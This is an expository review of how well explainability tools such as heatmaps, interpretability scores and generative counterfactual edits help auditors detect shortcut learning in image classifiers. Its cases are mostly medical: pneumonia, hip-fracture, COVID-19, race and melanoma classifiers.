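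The experiment therefore supports fairly modest claims about a unit, such as "the images that activate it most contain white patches". It gives little support to the claim that the unit detects white patches in ordinary images, and none to the claim that it responds to nothing else. An auditor can't solve this problem by keeping only the units that people interpret well, because units that were easy to interpret at extreme activations were not necessarily easy to interpret in the harder versions of the experiment.

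### A score that needs no participants

Running this experiment on all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would cost about $25,000. In 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel replaced the participants with a program that makes the same choice by measuring how similar the images look (*Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*). They call the resulting measure the Machine Interpretability Score.

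Let s(q, E) be the average similarity between a test image q and a set of reference images E. The similarities come from DreamSim, a model that other researchers tuned to match human judgements. If q₊ and E₊ are the strongly activating test image and references, and q₋ and E₋ are those from the other end of the range, the program's probability of choosing correctly is

p = σ(α × {[s(q₊, E₊) − s(q₊, E₋)] − [s(q₋, E₊) − s(q₋, E₋)]}),

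where σ converts any number into a probability and α adjusts the program's confidence. For example, if q₊ has similarities of 0.6 to E₊ and 0.3 to E₋, and q₋ has similarities of 0.35 and 0.5, the expression in curly brackets is 0.3 + 0.15 = 0.45. It is positive, so the program favours the right answer. A unit's score is the average of p over 20 such tasks.

The scores had a correlation of 0.80 with the human results for individual units, close to the maximum of 0.82 that the researchers estimate is possible given the noise in the human data. They also used the program to pick the 42 easiest and 42 hardest untested units in each of two networks, then ran the task with 236 new participants. People did best on the units the program rated easiest and worst on those it rated hardest. A successful prediction of new results is stronger evidence than a correlation with existing data.

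The researchers then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks. The networks' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet scoring highest. More accurate ImageNet classifiers tended to have lower scores (a correlation of about −0.5). In an exploratory comparison, the features of two kinds of sparse autoencoder were not systematically more readable than the units of the original layer.

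A high score doesn't show that anyone understands how the network classifies images. Even an untrained ResNet-50 scored above chance, apparently because its units responded to colour, which made each unit's top images look alike. The average score rose to about 0.93 after one pass through the training data, then fell as the network became more accurate. Zimmermann and colleagues suspect that the network first learns simple features such as colours and shapes, then replaces them with more complex ones. An auditor who used the score to choose a classifier might pick a less accurate one whose units are easy to label.

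### Practitioners looking for bugs

Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022), in *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, gave people a task much closer to an audit. They observed 18 machine learning practitioners, for an hour each, examining a network that identifies ten bird species. In a written brief, they told the practitioners that an intern had built the network and asked whether the company could deploy it or should improve it first.

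The researchers had planted bugs in the network through their choice of photographs. Every training picture of a gila woodpecker contained a cactus, and no other training picture did, so the network learned to use the cactus and made mistakes on test pictures without one. The network also learned to recognize hooded mergansers, a kind of duck, by the water around them. The test pictures of mergansers showed water too, so this shortcut caused no errors.

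The participants worked with SmoothGrad heatmaps, lists of the concepts that crowd workers had identified in the heatmaps, and a confusion matrix, a table of how often the network mistakes each species for each of the others. They earned a point for finding a bug and proposing a relevant correction, or half a point for finding the bug alone. The average score was 3.5 and the highest was 7. Balayn and colleagues count two thirds of the participants as successful.

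Most participants started from the errors in the confusion matrix and used the explanations to work out the cause. They did not think to look for bad features behind correct predictions unless the researchers prompted them, although some found one by chance. The hospital tag in the company's X-rays would be easy to miss if an auditor also started from the errors.

Participants also misread the explanations. Some assumed that whatever a heatmap highlighted on a correctly classified image must be a relevant feature. One concluded from a few pictures that the network relied on colour for most species, looked at more pictures that seemed to confirm this, and did not look for other bugs. People can make these mistakes even if every heatmap is faithful.

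The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how many bugs the participants would have found with only the photographs and the confusion matrix. The researchers also omitted from their plots three experienced participants who found fewer than two bugs, which makes the plotted results look better. And the brief had already prompted everyone to look for problems. In Adebayo and colleagues' 200-participant study, by contrast, the people who had no warning about a flaw did not conclusively reject the flawed networks.

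### Clinicians with good and bad advice

Most experiments with clinicians measure trust, usually with a questionnaire, or decision accuracy, which is how often the clinician is right with the model's help. They do not test whether clinicians can recognize that a model is unreliable, either in general or for certain patients. An explanation that simply persuaded doctors to follow a model would increase their trust and improve their decisions when the model was right, but it would also make it harder for them to notice a faulty model.

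*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) included only cases in which the advice, from a mock-up algorithm, was correct. Participants would therefore have become more accurate by agreeing with the advice more often, even if they had learned nothing from the explanations. The researchers acknowledge that incorrect advice could have different effects.

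Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested good and bad AI advice in a randomized experiment. Hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states read nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians received AI predictions with image-based explanations and 231 the predictions alone.

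Ordinary predictions with explanations raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 4.4 percentage points over their baseline. Systematically biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 points, and adding explanations did not reduce the harm, according to Patient Safety Learning's summary of the trial (2023). If the explanations had made the bias obvious, clinicians could have ignored the predictions and stayed near their baseline.

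This is the most direct clinical evidence here against relying on explanations to protect patients from a biased model. However, the study measured fault detection only indirectly. Its main outcome was the share of correct diagnoses, and a clinician could have suspected the model and still misdiagnosed the patient. An auditor can also compare hundreds of explanations, which may reveal a pattern that these clinicians would not see in nine cases.

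### What explanations add to predictions

Comparing doctors who have no AI with doctors who have both predictions and explanations mixes the effect of the predictions with the effect of the explanations. A three-stage experiment separates these effects by testing the same people first alone, then with the model's predictions, and finally with explanations as well.

The 2026 systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated only eight of the studies it covered (15.7 percent) as having a low risk of bias. One of the eight used this design with 35 neurosurgeons, who read 25 brain scans and received SmoothGrad heatmaps in the last stage.

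*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) used the design with nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar, who estimated the ages of fetuses from 65 ultrasound images in each stage. The model compares parts of an image with parts of its training images, called prototypes, and bases its estimate on the similarities. Its explanations show clinicians the matching parts. Because the explanation comes from the model's own calculation, it should be more faithful than a heatmap made afterwards. However, the four prototypes displayed accounted for an average of 80 percent of the model's reasoning, so the explanation was still incomplete.

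| Participants | Outcome | Alone | With predictions | With predictions and explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 neurosurgeons | Accuracy | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |
| 10 ultrasound clinicians | Average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |

In both studies, the predictions helped by a statistically significant amount, but adding explanations did not significantly improve on that. The ultrasound study was too small to rule out a useful benefit from the explanations. The changes reported for its ten participants imply a 95 percent confidence interval from about 4.5 days better to 1.7 days worse. Everyone also completed the stages in the same order, so practice may account for some of the gain.

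The effect of explanations varied widely between participants. Six improved, two of them by 7.1 days, and four got worse, one by 4.6 days. Age, clinical experience and earlier opinions about AI did not predict who would benefit. Participants who rated the explanations as helpful tended to improve, but Nicolson and colleagues note that an earlier experiment on prescribing, *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), found no correlation between how useful doctors considered explanations and how much the explanations influenced them. A hospital that asks its staff whether they find heatmaps helpful may therefore learn little about the heatmaps' effect.

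The ultrasound model on its own had an average error of 9.4 days, lower than the clinicians' average at any stage. The clinicians could have reduced their error by copying the model's estimates, so their average error doesn't show whether any of them could recognize the bad ones.

### Trust, reliance and knowing when to ignore the model

An auditor wants an explanation to reduce trust in a faulty model and leave trust in a sound one intact, so high trust ratings are not necessarily a good sign. The 2026 review describes a survey in which 97 clinicians rated Grad-CAM explanations highly for understandability and trust, but such ratings can't show whether the clinicians would have trusted a faulty model less.

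Nicolson and colleagues distinguish trust, an attitude, from reliance, the extent to which the model changes what a person does. One of their measures of reliance is the weight of advice:

(first estimate − revised estimate) / (first estimate − model's estimate).

If a sonographer first says 200 days, the model says 220, and the sonographer changes the answer to 213, the weight is 13/20 = 0.65. The average weight in the study was also 0.65 when participants had only predictions, and it was 0.71 with explanations, which was not a significant change. Agreement with "I trust the algorithm" went from 3.3 to 3.0 on a five-point scale, also not significant. The only significant change was a small rise in participants' confidence in their own estimates, from 3.33 to 3.39, although their accuracy did not improve significantly.

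The researchers also measured appropriate reliance, which comes closer to fault detection. They counted reliance as appropriate if a participant moved towards the model's estimate when it was more accurate than the participant's first answer, or did not move towards it when it was no better. Participants responded appropriately 65.8 percent of the time with predictions and 69.2 percent with explanations, again not a significant difference.

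This measure can count a good decision as over-reliance. Suppose the true age is 200 days, the sonographer first estimates 205, and the model estimates 190. Because the model's estimate is less accurate, a sonographer who then changes their estimate to 200 counts as over-relying on the model. The measure also concerns individual estimates, and a model can make occasional errors without having a systematic flaw.

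One participant wrote that the explanations made them lose interest in the algorithm's predictions, so they stopped revealing them. The participant's average error rose by 4.4 days. Ignoring the predictions was a mistake with this model but would have been sensible with a badly flawed one. The study did not include a flawed model, so it can't show whether the explanations would have helped clinicians tell a good model from a bad one.

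## Shortcuts found in published and deployed classifiers

Researchers have also found shortcuts that nobody planted, mostly in medical classifiers. In each case it matters what first made them suspicious, because a heatmap that exposes an unknown fault is more useful to an auditor than one that illustrates a fault already measured.

### Surgical ink and a certified melanoma classifier

Doctors sometimes mark a suspicious mole with gentian violet, a surgical ink. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019), researchers tested whether the ink affects a convolutional network approved in Europe as a medical device. They photographed 130 lesions with and without the ink, then cropped the markings out of the pictures. In the table, AUC is the probability that the network scores a random melanoma higher than a random benign mole, so 0.5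 is no better than chance.

| Images | Melanomas recognized (of 23) | Benign moles recognized (of 107) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 22 (95.7%) | 90 (84.1%) | 0.969 |
| With ink | 23 (100%) | 49 (45.8%) | 0.922 |
| Cropped | 23 (100%) | 104 (97.2%) | 0.993 |

The ink caused 41 additional false alarms. Because the same lesions appear in both sets of photographs, this shows that the network's output depends on the ink. The researchers also made gradient heatmaps, which linked the blue markings to the false alarms, but the comparison of photographs is enough to show the effect. They suggest that markings were more common on the melanomas in the training images. That would explain the fault, but the experiment didn't test it. The network also did better on cropped photographs than on the photographs without ink, so something else around the lesions, or their size in the picture, probably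 affected the scores too.

### Hospitals and scanners as evidence of disease

The invented pneumonia classifier with its hospital tag closely resembles a real one. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes networks trained on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2 percent of the images showed pneumonia, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2 percent did. A network trained on both had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two sources, but 0.815 on images from Indiana University's hospitals.

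Part of the high score came from recognizing the hospital. About 91 percent of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai, compared with 20 percent of the others. If a rule ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, and ties count as half, its AUC is

0.5 + (0.91 − 0.20)/2 ≈ 0.86.

Zech and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.861 for a rule that predicts pneumonia from the hospital alone, without using any information about the patient's lungs. When they tested their network on each hospital's patients separately, so that knowing the hospital didn't help, its AUC was only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH.

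To confirm the explanation, they assembled training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the two hospitals. When 5 percent of the training images from each hospital showed pneumonia, the AUC was 0.739 on images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rates were 9.9 percent at Mount Sinai and 0.1 percent at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on images from the two hospitals but fell to 0.641 on those from Indiana.

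Heatmaps had a smaller role. The researchers trained a second network to identify the hospital each image came from, and it was correct for more than 99.9 percent of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. Its heatmaps highlighted a metal token that radiographers place in the corner of the image. Because the heatmaps were made for this second network, they do not show that the pneumonia network used the token.

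Even the second network could identify the hospital without the token. When the researchers divided each NIH image into 49 regions, an average of about 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95 percent certainty. An auditor who erased the token from an X-ray and saw no change in a network's output might therefore wrongly conclude that the network does not use information about the hospital.

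Zech and colleagues found another cue only when they reviewed the X-rays by hand. A network could perfectly separate portable X-rays taken on Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency images were stored with black and white reversed.

Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, tested for this kind of shortcut without locating it in the image. They trained a network to detect hip fractures, then built test sets that matched patients with and without fractures on other characteristics. If the network detects the fracture itself, matching should make little difference to its performance.

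| Test set | AUC for fracture |
|---|---|
| Random selection | 0.77 |
| Matched by age and sex | 0.76 |
| Also matched by body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Also matched by scanner, order priority and other hospital variables | 0.52 |

The last result is indistinguishable from chance (95 percent confidence interval 0.46 to 0.58). Most of the network's apparent skill therefore came from the patient and hospital variables, although the test doesn't show which pixels revealed them. When Badgeley and colleagues applied the same method to a hip-fracture model by Gale and colleagues, the model's AUC stayed at 0.99. They had fewer variables to match in that case, but the result shows that the method doesn't lower every network's AUC.

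### COVID-19 classifiers

Early in the pandemic, researchers often trained COVID-19 classifiers on positive X-rays from one source and negative X-rays from another, so any consistent difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly. *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis* (2021) points out that most of the published papers it discusses took their negative X-rays from a collection of children aged one to five. A network could do well on such data just by distinguishing children from adults.

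DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained their own networks the way these publications did. One dataset combined 408 positive images, mainly from scientific papers and websites, with 112,120 negative images from the NIH. The networks lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from a second dataset. Simpler networks had the same problem. The drop remained when the researchers counted an outside X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it, so a difference in labelling didn't explain it.

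The researchers then used heatmaps to look for the cause. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the letters marking a patient's left or right side, arrows drawn on the images, the image edges and the shoulder region. Generative adversarial networks, trained to make negative X-rays look positive and vice versa, changed the lungs but also frequently added or removed the side markers.

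These altered images usually flipped the classifiers' predictions. The flips alone don't show which alteration was responsible, so the researchers also edited single features by hand. Swapping the side markers between a positive and a negative X-ray moved the predictions in the expected direction, and did so significantly more than swapping random patches of the same size. Moving the shoulders to the top of the image raised the predicted odds of COVID-19.

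Here the heatmaps helped uncover the shortcuts. The test on outside images showed that something was wrong, the heatmaps suggested possible causes, and the edits confirmed two of them. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that developers should have to use explanation tools before a medical classifier enters clinical use. Their experiments support also requiring tests on outside images and edited ones.

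Testing on outside data can also miss a shortcut that works everywhere. The same study found that networks can recognize a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam entered from the front or the back, at new hospitals too. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors treat with a chest tube. A network that detects the tube could score well at many hospitals and still miss untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most. In such cases, a heatmap might reveal a shortcut that the outside test score does not.

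A sensible heatmap doesn't rule out a shortcut, however. *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* (2021) describes a classifier by Bassi and Attux, whose experiments indicated bias from the datasets even though the classifier's heatmaps highlighted areas that radiologists also considered potentially important.

Some cues in COVID-19 data, such as sharpness and contrast, have no particular location in the image. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes detectors that each test a dataset for one kind of shortcut. If a detector can separate positive from negative images better than chance, the dataset contains that shortcut. COVIDx, an early public collection assembled by computer scientists, had shortcuts in both sharpness and contrast, while three collections curated by medical professionals had neither. A network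 could exploit the shortcuts found this way, but the detectors don't test whether any particular network does.

### Race in medical images

Earlier reports had found that diagnostic networks are less accurate for some racial groups. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images, a task that radiologists generally consider almost impossible. On chest X-rays from other hospitals, the networks' AUC was between 0.91 and 0.98.

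The researchers could not find the cue the networks used to predict race. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.65. The networks' AUC was still about 0.95 after the researchers clipped the brightest pixels to remove information about bone density. In most cases, the networks performed nearly as well on one ninth of the image as on the whole. They also did well on filtered images that the radiologists on the team could not recognize as X-rays.

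Gichoya and colleagues describe their heatmap experiments as "non-contributory" because no region consistently accounted for the predictions. Covering the highlighted regions lowered the AUC, but it remained at 0.67 or above.

The study shows that networks can learn to recognize race, but not that a given diagnostic network uses it. Gichoya and colleagues say they did not establish any new differences in accuracy between racial groups. The ability to recognize race may depend on the type of image. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022), networks predicted race less accurately from ultrasound videos of the heart, did not generalize well to other institutions, and seemed to rely on other patient characteristics associated with race.

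The result makes it much harder for an auditor to claim that an X-ray classifier doesn't use race. Nobody knows what to erase from the image, so the auditor can't test for the cue by removing it, as they could with a hospital tag. Gichoya and colleagues recommend measuring performance separately by race, sex and age, which doesn't require knowing the cue.

### Tags, backgrounds and meaningless pixels

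Classifiers of ordinary photographs also use shortcuts. Lapuschkin and colleagues reported in 2019 that a classifier relied on a source tag on photographs of horses. Like the hospital token, the tag appears in a specific part of the picture, and a person who sees it highlighted can understand the problem.

Other shortcuts involve the background. In *Trust through Transparency*, Moayeri (2025) gives the example of classifiers that fail to recognize an otter out of water, and argues that vision models rely on such correlations pervasively. He extends the search to ImageNet's many labels and ranks images by how strongly a spurious feature appears in them. An auditor can use this ranking to measure the difference in a network's accuracy between otters in water and otters on land.

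Carter, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, looked for evidence that people might not recognize at all. For an image x that a network assigns to label c, they search for a small set of pixels S with

f_c(x_S) ≥ τ,

where f_c is the network's confidence in the label, x_S is the image with every pixel outside S replaced by an average value, and τ is a threshold such as 0.99. The search starts with the whole image and repeatedly masks the pixel whose loss reduces the confidence least.

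On CIFAR-10, one network classified 92.5 percent of the full test images correctly and did equally well when it received only a selected 5 percent of each image's pixels. Four people who tried to classify such reduced images were right 19 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing. On ImageNet, a network needed an average of 9 percent of an image's pixels to reach 90 percent confidence. These pixels were often near the border, and for a picture of a giant panda they included bamboo.

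Carter and colleagues call this overinterpretation. They argue that the patterns are real regularities in the data, because new networks trained only on the selected pixels also reached about 92 to 95 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 50 to 54 percent for networks trained on randomly selected pixels. One weakness of this argument is that the original network selected the pixels after processing the whole image, so their positions may carry information about the label that the pixels would not otherwise provide.

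A set of pixels can also be sufficient for a label without being necessary. In the X-ray network with the formula L + 3T, suppose masking the lungs sets L to 0. On a tagged X-ray with L = 4, the tag alone gives a score of 3, which is enough for "pneumonia". But erasing only the tag leaves a score of 4, so the label doesn't change. The search therefore finds pixels that are enough to produce a label, but testing whether a particular diagnosis depended on them requires erasing them.

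The selected pixels also differed between networks. One network recognized 94.8 percent of images showing only the 5 percent of pixels selected for it, but a copy trained from a different random start recognized only 25.8 percent of the same images. Carter and colleagues add that a faithful explanation of such a network should look meaningless, so a method that favours sensible-looking heatmaps could hide the problem.

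### Older faults and newer models

The medical studies described so far examined convolutional networks, mostly of designs that are several years old. Newer networks are likely to have similar faults, because the shortcuts come from the data. If only the sick patients' images carry a certain mark, a large network can learn that as easily as a small one. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) notes that shortcut learning isn't limited to COVID-19 or to particular network designs, and that adding data doesn't necessarily help.

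Skin-lesion classifiers also still use shortcuts. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of seven visual artefacts, which concluded that current methods of removing bias do not eliminate it. The paper also cites a later audit by DeGrave and colleagues, in which dermatology classifiers used background skin texture and colour balance.

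Faults found in older classifiers may not be present in a new product. Many developers now start from medical foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on broad collections of medical images, and we can't tell from results on older networks whether a classifier built on a foundation model responds to surgical ink. A buyer could test this by photographing the same moles with and without the ink and comparing the classifier's outputs.

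### How the discoveries were made

Five of the medical investigations can be compared by what prompted them and what the heatmaps added.

| Investigation | What prompted it or gave the first evidence | What heatmaps added | What confirmed the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical ink | Photographs of the same moles with and without ink | An illustration | The same photographs |
| Pneumonia and hospital | Lower AUC at a third hospital system | An illustration, from a second network | Training sets with different pneumonia rates |
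| Hip fracture | Earlier work on hospital cues in pneumonia networks | Not needed for the test | Matched test sets |
| COVID-19 | Large drop in performance on outside data | Specific suspects | Swapped markers and moved shoulders |
| Race | Earlier reports of unequal accuracy | No consistent location | Nothing; the cue is still unknown |

None of the five cases began with a heatmap, and only in the COVID-19 study did heatmaps point to cues that edits later confirmed. This suggests that an auditor who has data from another hospital should test the classifier on it before making heatmaps. But the five cases aren't a random sample, and other researchers may well have found shortcuts by looking at heatmaps first.

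Readers can't calculate a detection rate for any of the tools from published studies, because the total number of shortcuts is unknown. Researchers have little reason to publish a heatmap that revealed nothing, and shortcuts that nobody noticed go unreported. Published studies also cover few products in clinical use. Of the networks in the five investigations, only the melanoma classifier had approval as a medical device, and the researchers trained most of the others themselves.

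## Audits that alter images and measure the response

The researchers who photographed moles with and without surgical ink could attribute the extra false alarms to the ink because the moles were the same in both sets. Auditors would like to test other properties the same way, such as lesion colour or the texture of the surrounding skin. Most are much harder to add or remove than ink, so researchers often use an image generator to produce the second picture.

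### Why an edit can show what a correlation can't

Suppose the hospital tag had no effect on the company's X-ray network, so that the gap between its logits was L, and L averaged 2 for patients with pneumonia and −2 for everyone else. Nine in ten of the hospital's patients have pneumonia, so the hospital's average would be 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 2 = 1.6. At the clinic, where one patient in twenty has it, the average would be 0.05 × 2 − 0.95 × 2 = −1.8. Tagged X-rays would score 3.4 higher on average than untagged ones, even though the tag had no effect. Erasing the tags would leave the scores unchanged, whereas in the company's actual network it would lower each tagged X-ray's score by 3.

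A heatmap with a bright corner leaves the same doubt, since several methods highlight a tag in networks that don't rely on it. The edit removes the doubt by holding the patient, the lungs and the scanner fixed. For n images, the estimated effect is

(1/n) Σᵢ [f(x′ᵢ) − f(xᵢ)],

where f is the logit or score under study and x′ᵢ is the edited copy of image xᵢ.

This average describes the tag only if the edit changes nothing else. *Causal-Adapter* (2025), which presents a generator for such edits, scores them for effectiveness and minimality. To measure effectiveness, the researchers train separate networks to detect the intended property in the edited image and check that it changed. Minimality means that everything else stayed the same. One measure penalizes an edited image that has barely moved away from its original class or has moved farther than real images of the new class.

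Image generators often change more than the attribute being tested. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026) gives the example of changing a person's sex in a photograph, which requires altering the beard or hairline while preserving the person's identity and every other attribute. Earlier generators also changed other attributes, so the researchers filtered their edited faces using written criteria based on ten attributes.

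The edited image should also resemble the images the classifier will be used on. Otherwise the output may change because the image is unfamiliar, as in the heatmap tests that black out pixels. Generators can produce very realistic images. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, eye specialists could hardly tell generated retinal images from real ones. But even a realistic edit can include a second change that the auditor didn't intend.

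### An audit of five dermatology classifiers

An auditor can also use a generator to discover which image properties affect a classifier's output. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (2023), DeGrave, Cai and colleagues used a generator to alter skin images in whatever ways shifted a classifier's output, then asked dermatologists what had changed. The final version appeared in a journal as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023).

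The researchers audited five networks that distinguish melanomas from harmless lesions that look similar. Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection are phone apps. ModelDerm 2018 is an academic network, and a later version is approved in Europe. DeepDerm reproduces another well-known academic network, and SIIM-ISIC is a smaller version of the winner of a 2020 competition. The researchers needed the full networks, including their weights, which the developers of some other classifiers declined to share.

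For each classifier, the researchers trained one generator on dermoscopic images, which doctors take through a magnifying skin scope, and another on ordinary clinical photographs. The generator receives an image and a target score and returns an altered copy. Its training minimizes the sum

L_real + L_target + 3 L_rec.

The first term is high when a second network can tell the copies from real images, and L_target is high when the classifier's score for the copy misses the target. L_rec is high when the generator can't recover the original image from the copy, which discourages unnecessary changes. The method's inventors gave this term a weight of 100. DeGrave and colleagues lowered the weight step by step until people could see the alterations, so the audit may favour cues that people can see.

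The researchers also fixed a flaw in the original method, in which the second network compared each copy only with real images that had received a similar score from the classifier. This rewarded the generator for adding anything common among high-scoring images, even if the classifier ignored it. To demonstrate this, they trained a classifier on images without red dots, then put a red dot in the corner of every melanoma image in the generator's training data. The revised method left the dot unchanged, but the original altered it when making an image look more benign or more malignant, which could have led an auditor to wrongly conclude that the classifier used it.

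The generators then made two copies of each reference image, one that the classifier called benign and one that it called malignant. Comparing the two copies guards against changes that a generator makes to every image. After discarding images with visible artefacts, the researchers used 100 dermoscopic and 92 clinical reference images for all five classifiers, giving 960 pairs. Two dermatologists independently judged which image in each pair looked more like melanoma and listed the differences. They didn't know which classifier a pair came from or which copy the classifier had called malignant. They described the first 100 pairs in their own words, and the researchers turned these descriptions into a menu for the rest that still allowed new entries.

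| Difference the dermatologists noted | Where it mattered | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | All five classifiers, in most pairs | Malignant, except for ModelDerm on dermoscopic images |
| More colours in the lesion | Both kinds of image | Usually malignant |
| Pinker surrounding skin | Mainly dermoscopic images; 42 percent of pairs for SIIM-ISIC | Depends on the classifier |
| More prominent skin grooves | Scanoma and ModelDerm, dermoscopic images | Benign |
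| Hair on the surrounding skin | Both kinds of image | Usually benign on dermoscopic images, sometimes malignant on clinical ones |

Dermatologists also look for dark pigmentation and multiple colours in a lesion. ModelDerm's developers trained it only on clinical photographs, which may explain the exception. The use of cues outside the lesion is harder to justify. Skin grooves and hair might carry information about the patient's age or the part of the body, but DeGrave and colleagues found no literature showing that dermatologists commonly use them to diagnose melanoma. They consider reliance on lighting or colour balance almost certainly undesirable.

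Software can tint an image without changing anything else, so they could test the colour cue directly. They shifted the colours of all 20,260 dermoscopic images and recorded the scores. Pinker images made DeepDerm's predictions more benign and Scanoma's more malignant, as the generated pairs had suggested. The largest average change was a drop of 0.17 in DeepDerm's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, which is enough to change a patient's result if the score is near the threshold.

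This check also shows that the frequencies in the table don't measure the strength of an effect. The dermatologists noted pinker skin most often for SIIM-ISIC, but tinting had its largest effect on DeepDerm. How often a cue appears in the pairs depends partly on how easily the generator can draw it and how easily a dermatologist can spot it.

The evidence for skin texture is weaker. No established technique could add skin grooves to an image without changing anything else, so the researchers had only the generated pairs, which usually differ in several ways. As with the altered COVID-19 X-rays, a flipped prediction doesn't show which difference caused it. The revised training discourages useless changes but doesn't measure the effect of each one separately. The clinical copies that the classifiers labeled malignant often had darker skin around the lesion. The researchers couldn't determine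 whether the darkening reflected skin tone or dim lighting, because the generator may mix the two.

Even so, the researchers learned much more from the audit than from heatmaps. The heatmaps they made for SIIM-ISIC with Grad-CAM, Kernel SHAP and a variant of Integrated Gradients showed only that the network may focus on the lesion. In the Allen School's *More than skin deep* (2024), Su-In Lee, who co-led the project, attributes this limitation to the way dermatological features overlap and differ in texture or tone.

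### A diffusion model with seven sliders

The red-dot test showed that the generator could leave an unused feature unchanged, but not how often the full audit would identify the feature that a classifier uses. Rahman and colleagues tested this for a different kind of audit, in which the auditor names the properties in advance.

The researchers trained a diffusion model, which generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. Seven numbers between 0 and 1 control the image, one for each feature on a checklist that dermatologists use for melanoma: pigment network, blue-whitish veil, vascular structures, pigmentation, streaks, dots and globules, and regression structures (areas where the lesion has faded). The researchers changed one number from 0 to 1, kept the other six and the starting noise fixed, and measured the change in a classifier's melanoma logit. For their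 main results, they averaged this change over 64 images based on the features of real benign lesions and 64 based on those of real melanomas.

Between 78.5 and 84.8 percent of the first generated images had unrealistic average colours, outside the range that covers 99 percent of real images. Rahman and colleagues traced this to the average colour of the starting noise and reduced the share to between 6.6 and 13.3 percent by adjusting it. The correction mattered because changing only the colour of a generated image moved the classifiers' logits by 0.84 to 2.49 on average. The images were still imperfect, as the melanoma classifiers had AUCs of 0.87 to 0.91 on real test images but 0.63 to 0.68 on generated ones.

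A separate network, trained on experts' labels, measured how each slider changed the features. Each of the sliders for pigment network, vascular structures, pigmentation and regression raised its own feature more than any other slider did. The sliders for veil, streaks, and dots and globules failed this test.

### Why the first validity test failed

Before auditing any melanoma classifier, Rahman and colleagues wrote down a rule for deciding whether the audit worked. They trained one network to detect pigmentation and another to detect blue-whitish veil. For each of these controls, the slider for the feature it was trained to detect had to produce the largest positive and significant effect in at least three of four sets of generated images. A third network, trained on randomly shuffled melanoma labels, had to respond only weakly.

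The pigmentation network passed in all four sets, and the veil network failed in all four. By its own rule, the audit was invalid.

The training data for the veil network explain much of the failure. The researchers had labelled the quarter of images with the highest veil scores as positive and the quarter with the lowest as negative. But veil is so rare that nearly every image scores close to zero, and only 41 of 33,126 reach 0.5. The two groups therefore differed by 0.33 standard deviations in veil, compared with 1.22 in vascular structures, so training a network to separate them would encourage it to detect blood vessels. In the audit, the vascular and pigmentation sliders each raised the network's logit by 4.9, while the veil slider raised it by 1.2, so the audit may well have described the network correctly. The veil slider's own weakness may also have contributed to the failure.

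For the next controls, the researchers paired each image that scored high on a feature with one that scored low on it but had the same diagnosis and similar scores on the other six features. They trained four networks for each of the four features with working sliders, and the audit identified the right feature for all 16. Because the same labelling network supplied the labels for both the generator and these controls, the researchers repeated the test with labels from the separate checking network. The audit was right for all 12 new controls. The researchers left regression out of this repeat because only 37 pairs were similar enough, fewer than the minimum of 50.

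| Method | First pair of controls | Matched controls, original labels | Matched controls, new labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliders | Failed on veil | 16 of 16 | 12 of 12 |
| TCAV, the researchers' version | Passed both | 11 of 16 | Not tested |
| TCAV, from the Captum software library | Failed both | 0 of 3 | Not tested |
| Regression on real images | No rule set | 16 of 16 | 12 of 12 |

TCAV's success with the veil network gives little reassurance, because its example images were chosen using the same veil scores as the network's labels, so both had the same bias towards blood vessels. Some of its failures on the matched controls have a technical cause. In two of the three network designs, only an average and a weighted sum follow the last layer tested, so the gradient at that layer is the same for every image. Since TCAV measures the share of images with a positive sensitivity, each run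 there gives exactly 0 or 1. An auditor could avoid this by choosing an earlier layer, and the results count against these versions of TCAV more than against the idea behind the method.

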